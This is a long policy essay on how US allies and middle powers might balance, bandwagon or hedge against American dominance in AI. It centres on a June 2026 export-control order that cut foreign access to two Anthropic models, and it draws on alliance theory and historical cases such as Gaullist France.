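# Hedging, bandwagoning and balancing: how allies respond to an emerging AI hegemon

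## America's lead in AI and its allies' dependence on it

When one state pulls ahead in a technology that others need, its allies have to decide how closely to tie themselves to it. Scholars of international relations distinguish three broad responses. Balancing means building up one's own strength, or joining with others, to resist the leader. Bandwagoning means siding with the leader for safety or a share of the gains. Hedging means staying close to the leader while taking some precautions in case relations go badly.

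The United States leads in artificial intelligence, with China second. Much of the world gets its most capable AI models from American companies, along with the chips and data centres that run them. An emerging AI hegemon is a state whose lead is large enough, or growing fast enough, that other states expect it to set the terms of their access to the technology. The governments that have to respond are mostly middle powers, which have economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI. Their terms of access changed quickly in June 2026.

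### The June 2026 access cut

In early April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which cites the newspaper's report via TechCrunch. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The list includes no Gulf state, though it may be incomplete.

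President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), developers may voluntarily let federal agencies examine an advanced model for up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models that share one underlying system. It released Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality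 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the text. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

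Neither legal ground for the order fits well. In three published opinions, the department had taken the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about AI, noting that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) or its code. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued within two weeks. But the order's breadth mattered more to allies than its legal basis. The department used a rule about hostile intelligence services to demand a licence for every foreigner, with no exception for treaty allies.

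Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and had needed none (S&P Global, 2026).

Washington's reasons for acting are still disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Washington acted because Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About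 AI Governance* records a rival account, that Washington acted because Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If so, the dispute concerned an ally's access from the start.

Access came back in stages, with Americans first. On 26 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", and Anthropic restored it to some US organisations. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 on 9 July, when Quartz (2026) described it as available only to a narrow set of American organisations.

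The letter named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that its other models would stay available. The organisations that joined on 2 June therefore lost the newest model, for a few weeks or longer, but probably kept the older Mythos Preview. Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment slightly oversimplify in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) when they describe allies as gaining access and losing it within a fortnight. They are still right that foreign access to frontier AI depends on the US government's choices.

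OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, had a similar experience but received no letter. At the government's request, it first launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 partners, whose names it shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them" and should not become the default. It released the model to the public on 9 July with the administration's approval. By mid-July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the government had taken over the choice of early users from the companies.

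The administration finalised a standing framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the president, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allied ministries therefore have to decide what to build on American AI without knowing the rules that govern their access to it.

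### How large the lead is

The United States is furthest ahead in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, it had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, roughly the combined power of large groups of AI chips, in May 2025. China had 15 percent, and all other countries shared the remaining tenth. The figures are a year and a half old, but spending since then gives no sign of a reversal. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projects that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together make more than $700 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

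Private investment looks even more lopsided. The Stanford AI Index, which Brookings cites, estimates nearly $286 billion in the United States in 2025 against $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. This ratio overstates the gap because the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs.

The race looks closer when measured by the number of notable models. For 2024, Segal gives 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. For 2025, Brookings, citing South Korean government figures, reports 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean. If the two counts use the same criteria, the ratio of American to Chinese models fell from about 2.7 to about 1.7 in one year. However, these counts don't show which models are best, and the quality of the second-best option matters most to an ally weighing alternatives.

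That option is usually an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. Many of the strongest are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its composite index of capability. That gap is about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, finds a longer lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to its performance on unfamiliar work.

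Many users accept the lag. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to an article in Lawfare. OpenRouter's customers can switch freely and care about price, so their choices are a poor guide to what a defence ministry would choose, but the figure shows that the Chinese models are good enough for much ordinary work.

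The claims that America leads in AI, that it dominates AI, and that it has a decisive advantage are often confused. A country leads if it is ahead of the others. A supplier dominates a market if a customer it turns away has no adequate substitute. A decisive advantage is much larger than either. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for superiority great enough to let its holder dominate the world completely.

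The United States clearly leads in AI. It also comes close to dominance over its allies in advanced AI chips and the compute they provide, because few allies would or could equip a large data centre without American designs. Its dominance in models is partial and depends on the task. An office that lost Fable 5 in June could translate documents with a model some months older and barely notice the difference. The loss might matter much more to a power company defending its network against attackers using the newest systems.

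No country has a decisive advantage in AI. China fields models within months of the best American ones, and America's chip supply depends on factories and machines in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But Segal points out that if AI systems come to speed up their own development, the gap between leaders and followers could become impossible to close. Even a constant lag of four months would leave a follower further behind in capability if each month brought more progress.

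### Where the dependence lies

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, challenged the older view that economic ties restrain states because both sides lose when trade stops. They argue that new users of global networks tend to join whichever hub already has the most users, so over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Only a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

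A state can use a hub as a weapon only if its domestic institutions let it give orders to the hub's owner and its target cannot easily switch to an alternative. In the case of the June letter, the first condition was clearly met. According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had access to a model that one American company controlled, and one cabinet secretary's signature was enough to stop it, without a vote in Congress or any action abroad. The second condition was only partly met, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products were still on sale.

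To gain influence from a chokepoint, a government must also make access conditional on a change in the other side's conduct. The June order demonstrated a means of coercion, but it came with no public demand on any ally, and no one has shown that it was an attempt to coerce them. How much such an attempt could achieve varies across the layers of the AI stack.

The United States controls exports of advanced chips through licences. Its foreign direct product rules extend that control to some goods made abroad with American technology. In 2025 Washington imposed a licence requirement on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed it. Allies rely on American chips even when they are trying to escape dependence on the United States. Japan's Noetra project, which has funding from 44 companies and organisations, aims to build Japanese models for robots and industry. It plans a cluster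 of about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs, and Brookings notes that this leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction. Chips already delivered would keep working after a ban, so the effects would build gradually as buyers found themselves unable to expand their clusters or replace parts.

Many organisations rent computing from American cloud providers instead of owning chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell AI models, including Fable 5, so a customer may depend on the same company for both computing and models. Brookings expects that Washington could respond to an independent AI effort by middle powers by tightening the conditions on use in cloud contracts. Washington can also gather information through these providers (the panopticon effect), because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel them to hand over data that they store abroad.

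**Models.** Access to a closed model can end within hours, as it did on 12 June. But models are also the easiest layer to replace, because a country can switch to one whose weights it has already downloaded, and no government can recall those. Running a downloaded model for a whole civil service takes a lot of compute, so the country still depends on access to chips.

**Security guarantees.** American military protection affects how hard an ally will push on any of the layers above, though it is not itself part of the AI stack. A government that relies on American troops or nuclear deterrence has to consider whether a quarrel over cloud procurement might spread to defence. Brookings lists pressure through security relationships among the reactions a middle-power coalition should prepare for. This is a forecast, not a record of something Washington has done over AI.

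The United States also depends on its allies. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory that American AI companies cannot do without. Brookings warns that using this dependence to apply pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid, while Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider leverage at supply-chain chokepoints valuable in almost every technological future. The two positions overlap somewhat, since Brookings also wants the mutual dependence to be visible enough to encourage restraint in Washington.

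A government can weaken a chokepoint by using it. The Lawfare article argues that when Washington shows that access can vanish overnight, every other government learns that relying on American AI is risky, and the most available alternatives are open models from China. The reasoning is sound, but the OpenRouter figures are weak evidence for it. The Chinese share began rising in late 2024, long before the June order, and low prices would explain much of the rise even if nobody feared losing American access.

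### American access policy since January 2025

The June order interrupted a policy shift towards selling allies as much American AI as possible. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy none. All other countries faced national caps on the number of chips they could buy, though approved companies could obtain more. This middle group included India and the Gulf states, as well as Poland, Portugal and several other members of both NATO and the European Union. The rule also put controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

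The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. Under the published tiers, allies had known where they stood, even if they disliked it. The administration replaced the tiers with a series of deals and invitations. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with federal financing to support the sales. The aim was for other countries to build on American technology before they could build on China's.

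Pax Silica followed in December 2025. This US-led group of states cooperates on the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and semiconductors to computing infrastructure and models. Its members sign a declaration, not a defence pact. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and, since late June, the European Union. Brookings judges that it offers real protection against Chinese pressure on supplies, but on terms that reflect American interests in the contest with China. In June 2026, the month Washington cut off foreign access to Fable 5, a wider group of 35 signed a looser American text, the AI Opportunity Statement.

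China has also been recruiting partners. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and it was formed a year later with 29 founding members. One of them, Kazakhstan, also signed the Pax Silica declaration.

That overlap seems to have prompted the most explicit attempt so far to make states choose. On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Brookings, the drafters describe the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment rather than a membership subscription, and tell recipients they cannot combine it with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft is undated, Reuters could not establish whether the department would ever send it, and the department declined to comment.

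The draft is obviously aimed at the Chinese organisation, but it never mentions China. Brookings reads the wording as broad enough to cover a joint European, Japanese and South Korean effort unconnected to Beijing. If the department sent such a letter and enforced it that way, it would attach to American AI the kind of condition that the June order lacked. The unsent draft is evidence only of what some officials wanted.

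### Treaty allies and other partners

The word "ally" covers very different relationships with the United States. Most European governments are allies in the strict sense because they belong to NATO, whose members promise in Article 5 of the 1949 treaty to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta belong to the European Union but not to NATO, so the Union's decisions are not made only by America's treaty allies.

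India has no mutual defence treaty with the United States and has long avoided alliances on principle. Washington has called it a "major defense partner" since 2016, a status that eases trade in military technology.

The Gulf states host American bases but have no such treaty either. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar are "major non-NATO allies", a status Trump extended to Saudi Arabia in November 2025. It brings privileges in arms sales and research but no promise of defence. The United Arab Emirates is a major defense partner, like India. Qatar also has a stronger commitment from an executive order of October 2025, in which Trump pledged to regard an attack on it as a threat to American security, though a later president could revoke the order unilaterally.

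A defence treaty with the United States has been a poor predictor of access to American AI. The diffusion rule put Poland, a NATO member, in the same tier as India and the Emirates. Anthropic's June expansion reportedly included India and neutral Switzerland, and the Commerce Department's letter ten days later shut out Canadians and Chinese on the same terms. The treaties have more effect on what a government could lose in a dispute with Washington. A European government that defies Washington over AI has to consider American support for its defence against Russia, whereas India has no American security guarantee to lose.

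## Balancing and what balance-of-threat theory predicts

### From power to threat

America's allies are not combining against its lead in AI, as they would be if states always resisted the strongest among them. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) makes the best-known modern argument for expecting such resistance. No world government protects states from one another, so each has to see to its own survival, and a state that grows much stronger than the rest endangers them whatever its leaders intend. "Secondary states, if they are free to choose, flock to the weaker side," Waltz wrote, in a passage that Stephen Walt quotes in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988). They are safer there and their partners value them more, provided the coalition becomes strong enough to deter an attack.

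The Cold War fits this theory poorly. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, yet Britain, France, West Germany and Japan all sided with the Americans. By the 1980s the American coalition had more than three times the economic output of the Soviet one, and the rich states showed no sign of switching to the weaker side. In Fletcher Security Review's *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), Walt, who studied under Waltz at Berkeley, recalls puzzling over this as a doctoral student.

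His answer, balance-of-threat theory, is that states ally against whichever state threatens them most. Strength is only part of what makes a state threatening, and he names four components of threat. Aggregate power is the sum of a state's resources, such as population, industry and armed forces. Proximity matters because a neighbour is easier to attack than a distant country. Offensive capability is the means to take another state's territory or overturn its government with losses the attacker would accept. Perceived intentions are what other governments believe the state wants, above all whether it means to expand at their expense.

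The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States, but it bordered or was near the countries choosing sides, kept a large army built for taking territory, and had leaders committed to spreading communism. The United States was an ocean away and did not want their land. Walt explains the 1991 Gulf War the same way. More than thirty countries, with a combined economy he puts at roughly a hundred times Iraq's, joined forces against a state that was dangerous but not especially strong.

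In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt defines balancing as allying with others against the prevailing threat and bandwagoning as aligning with the source of danger. Because both definitions depend on threat rather than strength, a state that joins the world's strongest power out of fear of another state is balancing, although in everyday speech it would be called joining the winning side.

Walt expects balancing to be the normal response because bandwagoning requires so much trust. Siding with a dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", he writes in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985). If that power later turns on its partners, they may have no one left to help them. A state also gains more influence by joining the more vulnerable side, because that side needs its help.

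### Walt's evidence and his exceptions

Walt first tested the theory on alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found balancing far more common than bandwagoning. According to Wikisum's notes on *The Origins of Alliances*, he also found that shared ideology mattered much less than people supposed, and he rejected the idea that foreign aid makes alliances more likely. The finding on aid is relevant to Washington's AI export programme, which is based partly on the hope that customers will become political supporters. Walt's work suggests that governments mostly accept help from states they already had reason to side with.

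His 1988 article on Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan is a harder test, because weak states on the edge of a great power's territory ought to be the most likely to give in. In 1946 Iran had Soviet troops on its soil and two Soviet-backed breakaway republics in its north. Prime Minister Ahmad Qavam tried conciliation first. He offered Moscow an oil agreement subject to parliament's approval, and in August he brought three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. By late September he had concluded that this was not working, and in October he expelled the communists. The government then prepared to send troops to retake the province of Azerbaijan. Iran resisted even though its leaders had received vague answers when they repeatedly asked what American help would mean in practice. One American ambassador remarked that the United States could not give Iran "an insurance policy against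 all dangers".

Turkey made a similar choice in 1946, when it declared that it would fight alone if necessary to keep Soviet bases off the Turkish Straits. Its later position was closer to that of America's allies today. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson warned Ankara that it could not use American-supplied weapons to invade Cyprus, and that NATO might not protect it if an invasion drew in the Soviet Union. In the 1970s Congress imposed an arms embargo. Turkey responded by improving its relations with Moscow and accepting Soviet economic aid, but it stayed in NATO. The American restrictions damaged the relationship, but Turkey still saw the Soviet Union as the greater danger.

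In South Asia the main threats were local. Pakistan sought help against India, first from the United States and then from China. India bought arms from both superpowers after its 1962 war with China and later relied heavily on the Soviet Union. Even then, it insisted on producing some weapons at home and kept buying from Britain and France.

These cases support Walt's claim that geography and conduct matter as well as power. They are weaker evidence that balancing is the general rule, since he chose countries with obvious enemies. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) disputes that rule, arguing that states also join a stronger side for gain when nobody threatens them.

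Walt allows for bandwagoning out of fear under three conditions. A very weak state may give in because resisting would not change the outcome and would invite punishment. A state may also give in if it can find no allies. In a war, states may join the winning side once the result looks certain. Finland met all three conditions when it deferred to Moscow on foreign policy after its defeat in 1944.

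For AI, the third condition is the most open to argument. A government has reason to preserve its alternatives if it thinks the contest is still open. But if it thinks AI systems will soon speed up their own development, and so make the leader's advantage permanent, it has reason to settle with the leader early, while it still has something to offer. Two governments could therefore accept Walt's theory and agree on the present facts about American AI, yet do opposite things because they disagree about the technology's future.

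### The four components applied to an AI leader

Aggregate power is the easiest factor to score. The United States has a very wide lead in computing, and Brookings judges that no coalition of middle powers could match American spending dollar for dollar. However, most of this computing power belongs to companies, whose assets may not count as the government's power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, 2026) gives reasons to count them. Governments can buy what companies build, they may draw the companies closer over time, and foreigners may assume a close link even where none exists. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a measure of American state power. The June order on Fable 5 gave allies much firmer evidence that companies' assets count as state power.

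A state's power alone predicts little about whether its allies will balance against it. America's share of world output was largest around 1950, when its allies wanted it to be more involved in their affairs.

Proximity is much harder to carry over to AI because software, unlike an army, doesn't lose strength over distance. An American company can switch off a model in Seoul as easily as in Seattle, and hackers can attack a power grid from any continent. One solution is to treat proximity as part of offensive capability. Dylan Motin's *Bandwagoning in International Relations* does this, according to E-International Relations' review, on the grounds that distance matters only because it limits the harm one state can do to another. AI would then make a faraway leader more threatening where code alone can do damage, but not where an attacker needs troops.

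Alternatively, proximity could mean exposure, or how much of a country's computing runs on systems that the leader's companies own, operate or update. Hackers can attack from any distance but need a way in, which a supplier already has. On this measure, a government that keeps its tax records with an American cloud provider is closer to the United States than one that runs its own servers, regardless of geography. But the most exposed ally has both the most to fear from the leader and the most to lose by resisting it. Anyone testing the theory has to decide in advance which effect should be stronger, or the measure will fit any result.

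Offensive capability in AI is most visible in cyber operations. Claude Mythos was valuable to power and water companies because it could find flaws in software, a skill that attackers also want. Whether the model threatens an ally therefore depends heavily on who has it. If a European utility and an American agency can both use it, the utility can repair its systems before anyone exploits them. If only the Americans have it, they know of flaws in the utility's systems that the utility can't see. Sharing such a model lowers the threat its owner poses, and the June order briefly raised that threat. Patell and Guest also list more distant threats, including new weapons and expertly designed influence campaigns. They doubt that any of this would let one country dominate the rest, since it would first have to protect itself against nuclear retaliation.

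Walt's balance-of-threat theory grew out of fears of conquest. By that standard, an ally that loses access to an AI model suffers only a minor harm, because it keeps its territory. An AI leader comes closer to being a threat in Walt's sense if its systems can disable an ally's infrastructure, or if the ally's administration can no longer function without them.

The remaining factor is perceived intentions, where the American position has changed most. Walt (2026) argues in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that President Trump has done almost everything balance-of-threat theory warns against: claiming territory from allies, including Greenland, threatening tariffs to extract concessions, and treating prior agreements as open to renegotiation. Walt is a fierce critic of the administration and devised the theory himself, and he has admitted in another context that he is not its most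 objective judge. But Denmark had been one of America's most willing partners for decades, and its military intelligence service warned in December 2025 that Washington no longer ruled out force even against allies.

The June order does not entirely fit this picture. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *The Moonshot* (2026) that Washington acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and never seriously considered the effect on allies, who were "mere collateral damage". Leicht takes this as a sign of how powerless the rest of the world has become in AI policy. Balance-of-threat theory does not obviously account for such carelessness. It covers a leader that intends harm, and an ally can sometimes bargain with such a leader by finding out what it wants. When the harm comes from carelessness, there is no demand for the ally to meet. An ally that fears carelessness therefore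 has good reason to want a spare supplier but little reason to join a coalition against the United States.

### How a leader could signal restraint

If intentions matter as much as Walt claims, a leader whose promises are believed can reduce opposition without giving up its lead. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish costly signals from foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal changes what the leader stands to lose. For example, it might commit itself so publicly that breaking its word would ruin its reputation, which scholars call tying one's hands. A foreclosure guarantee goes further and makes the harmful act difficult or impossible.

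Two problems weaken such signals. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a promise made today must still hold when the leader is far stronger and the consequences of breaking it look trivial. An aggressive government could act with restraint now and wait until it is stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that governments change. An observer may correctly judge the current president's intentions but learn nothing about the next one's.

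Allies are easier to reassure than adversaries because most of them worry about interruption and pressure, not survival. They also deal with Washington constantly, so breaking a promise in one area can lose it cooperation in another. But the type shift problem is as bad for them as for anyone. The Biden administration's diffusion rule, which favoured close allies, lasted only four months. A statute exempting treaty allies from controls on AI models would be harder to undo than a regulation. Depositing a model's weights in a data centre under an ally's control would be a small-scale foreclosure guarantee and harder still to undo, since Washington could withhold future versions but could not recall the one already there. American companies would probably resist this because it would mean trusting the ally to guard the weights against theft.

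### Why few states balanced after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States without a rival of comparable strength, a condition scholars call unipolarity. Waltz's theory implied that other states would combine against the United States. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea resisted in various ways, but America's allies remained its allies. Waltz maintained, in an essay reprinted in John Ikenberry's collection *America Unrivaled* (2002), that a new balance would form eventually, though his theory could not predict when. A prediction with no date is hard to refute, and other scholars looked for a better explanation.

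William Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) attributes the lack of balancing against the United States mainly to the size of its lead. The United States was so far ahead in every element of power that no plausible coalition could catch up, and states that tried would only harm themselves. Alliances are also an inefficient way to produce power, because their members have to agree on who pays and who leads. Geography also made balancing less likely. The great coalitions of the past formed against states in the middle of a continent, such as France and Germany, while two oceans separate the United States from the other major powers. Wohlforth concluded that unipolarity would be durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was an American withdrawal from world affairs. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* disputes that unipolarity is peaceful, arguing that a dominant state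 is likely to fight many wars against minor opponents.

Jack Levy and William Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, questioned whether a lack of balancing against a dominant power needs explaining. They examined five centuries of alliances and found that states often combined against the leading land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power in the world. The more power the sea power held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' land. On their account, scholars mistakenly applied a theory about Europe to the whole world.

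Walt himself explains allies' choices by how the United States behaves. His *Alliances in a Unipolar World* (2008) predicted that military balancing against the United States would remain unlikely unless Washington began a major effort to expand. He thought middle-sized powers might seek other partners to reduce their dependence, and weaker states would tend to ally with the United States against local enemies. In his 2026 column, he adds that the allies stayed partly from institutional habit, partly because American protection was a good bargain, and partly because Washington directed its worst impulses at other people.

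These explanations were hard to separate while America was both far ahead and fairly restrained towards its friends, but their predictions now differ. If Wohlforth is right, allies should put up with a good deal of bad treatment as long as the gap stays wide, whereas Walt's explanation predicts that bad treatment will drive them away even though the gap has not narrowed.

The US lead in AI is much wider in computing power than in models. This complicates Wohlforth's argument, because an ally can use open models to reduce its dependence without matching the United States in anything. Levy and Thompson's argument carries over surprisingly well, because an AI leader that sells access to its systems resembles a sea power that wants customers. The comparison holds only while the leader keeps selling. A leader that cut off friends and enemies alike, as Washington in effect did on 12 June, would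 soon lose the advantage that Levy and Thompson describe.

### Internal, external and soft balancing

In *Grand Strategy*, Christopher McCallion (2024) describes two basic ways states can balance. Internal balancing means building up one's own capabilities, and external balancing means combining with other states. A national programme to train advanced AI models could be internal balancing if its purpose is to resist the leader. The most drastic form of external balancing would be aligning with China. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that allies should be willing to do this, and to stop supplying the United States with AI chips, if Washington denies them AI they need for their security and Beijing offers it. The threat might be useful in a negotiation, but under Walt's theory carrying it out would make sense only for a country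 that had come to fear the United States more than China.

Two 2005 articles describe a milder response, which they call soft balancing. Robert Pape's *Soft Balancing against the United States* defines it as the use of nonmilitary tools to delay, frustrate and undermine aggressive American policies without challenging American military superiority. A state might refuse the use of its territory, delay a plan through international institutions, or strengthen economic groupings that exclude the leader. T. V. Paul's *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* emphasises informal understandings between states that stop short of an alliance. Paul expects this behaviour when the leader's conduct is worrying but does not yet threaten other major states' sovereignty, and when those states still benefit from the security and trade the leader provides. The standard example is the run-up to the 2003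 Iraq war, when France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion at the United Nations and Turkey's parliament refused passage to American ground troops.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth's *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) argues that calling ordinary diplomacy "soft balancing" misreads it as resistance to American power. Governments oppose American policies for many reasons, including trade, regional interests, domestic politics and disagreement about whether a policy is wise. Turkey's legislators, for example, had voters who hated the Iraq war. To demonstrate soft balancing, a scholar has to show that a government acted to restrain the United States and would have behaved differently if America had been weaker. Brooks and Wohlforth examined the leading cases, including Russia's partnerships with other powers and the European Union's defence plans, and found that other motives explained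 them better.

The objection is persuasive, and it applies to much of what people now call resistance to American AI. A government may act for reasons that have little to do with American power. It may fund a local language model because American companies serve its citizens' language badly, or regulate chatbots because parents have complained.

Siyi Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends that small groups of states pool their positions in the AI supply chain, such as lithography or photonic components, to deter coercion by a superpower. Liu does not call this soft balancing, but it would qualify because deterring the leader is part of its stated purpose. As a caution, she notes that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korea built up its own suppliers. Members of a coalition that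 used its chokepoints against Washington would risk losing their customers in the same way.

### France inside NATO

Allies sometimes take harder measures while remaining allies, and France under Charles de Gaulle is the clearest case. France exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960, after years of work against American wishes. De Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris. In March 1966 he told President Johnson that France was leaving NATO's integrated military command, and within about a year American troops and NATO's headquarters had left French soil. But France remained a party to the treaty, and in 1967 its generals quietly agreed with NATO's commanders on how French forces might fight alongside the alliance in a war. France rejoined the command in 2009 but kept its nuclear weapons out of NATO's joint planning.

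Scholars can read this as balancing against the United States or as something less. The bomb's main target was the Soviet Union, so by Walt's definition France was still balancing against Moscow but no longer relying on the United States to do it. The 1966 withdrawal is better evidence of resistance to American power, since it took French forces out of an American-led chain of command. Even then, de Gaulle never considered leaving the Western side. He could risk defying Washington partly because the Americans had to defend West Germany in any case, and France lay behind it.

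An ally facing an AI cut-off lacks this advantage, because a supplier can exclude one customer while serving its neighbour. The nuclear comparison also breaks down because France did not have to keep pace with the Soviet Union. Its much smaller arsenal was enough, since a few dozen bombs on Soviet cities would have done more damage than any conquest was worth. A frontier AI model, by contrast, loses much of its value within months as better ones appear, so a country that wants to stay level has to keep paying.

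A dispute over computers in those years is a closer parallel to AI than the bomb itself. In the mid-1960s Washington held up the export of powerful American computers that France wanted for its weapons laboratories. De Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a state programme to create a French computer industry. France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, but the Plan Calcul never produced a serious rival to IBM, then the dominant American manufacturer. France achieved independence in nuclear weapons, where a fixed amount of capability was enough, but not in computers, where it had to keep up with a competitor that kept improving.

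### The price of a joint frontier model

Leicht has tried to work out what full balancing in AI would cost. He proposes that a group of democracies build its own frontier model. The group would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia and leave places open for Britain, Japan and South Korea. He estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, with governments bearing most of the initial cost.

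| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, in reasonably secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation and subsidies to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including payments to lure researchers from American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying up existing AI companies' teams and technology | $25 billion |
| Temporary computing while the data centres are under construction | $25 billion |
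| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items total between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that his hardware figures could be well off but thinks the order of magnitude is right. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026) recorded in June, he expected the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it near $600 billion by December 2026.

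The project would cost $125 billion a year at the original price. That is less than a fifth of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026, and about half a percent of the combined annual output of the European Union, Canada and Australia. Rich countries have borrowed more than that in emergencies. Leicht's doubts are mainly political. Finance ministries would have to take on debt for a speculative venture with no clear market, and keep paying for years while Washington tried to break up the coalition. He thinks America would offer individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls in return for leaving, and he is not sure that Britain, for one, would refuse.

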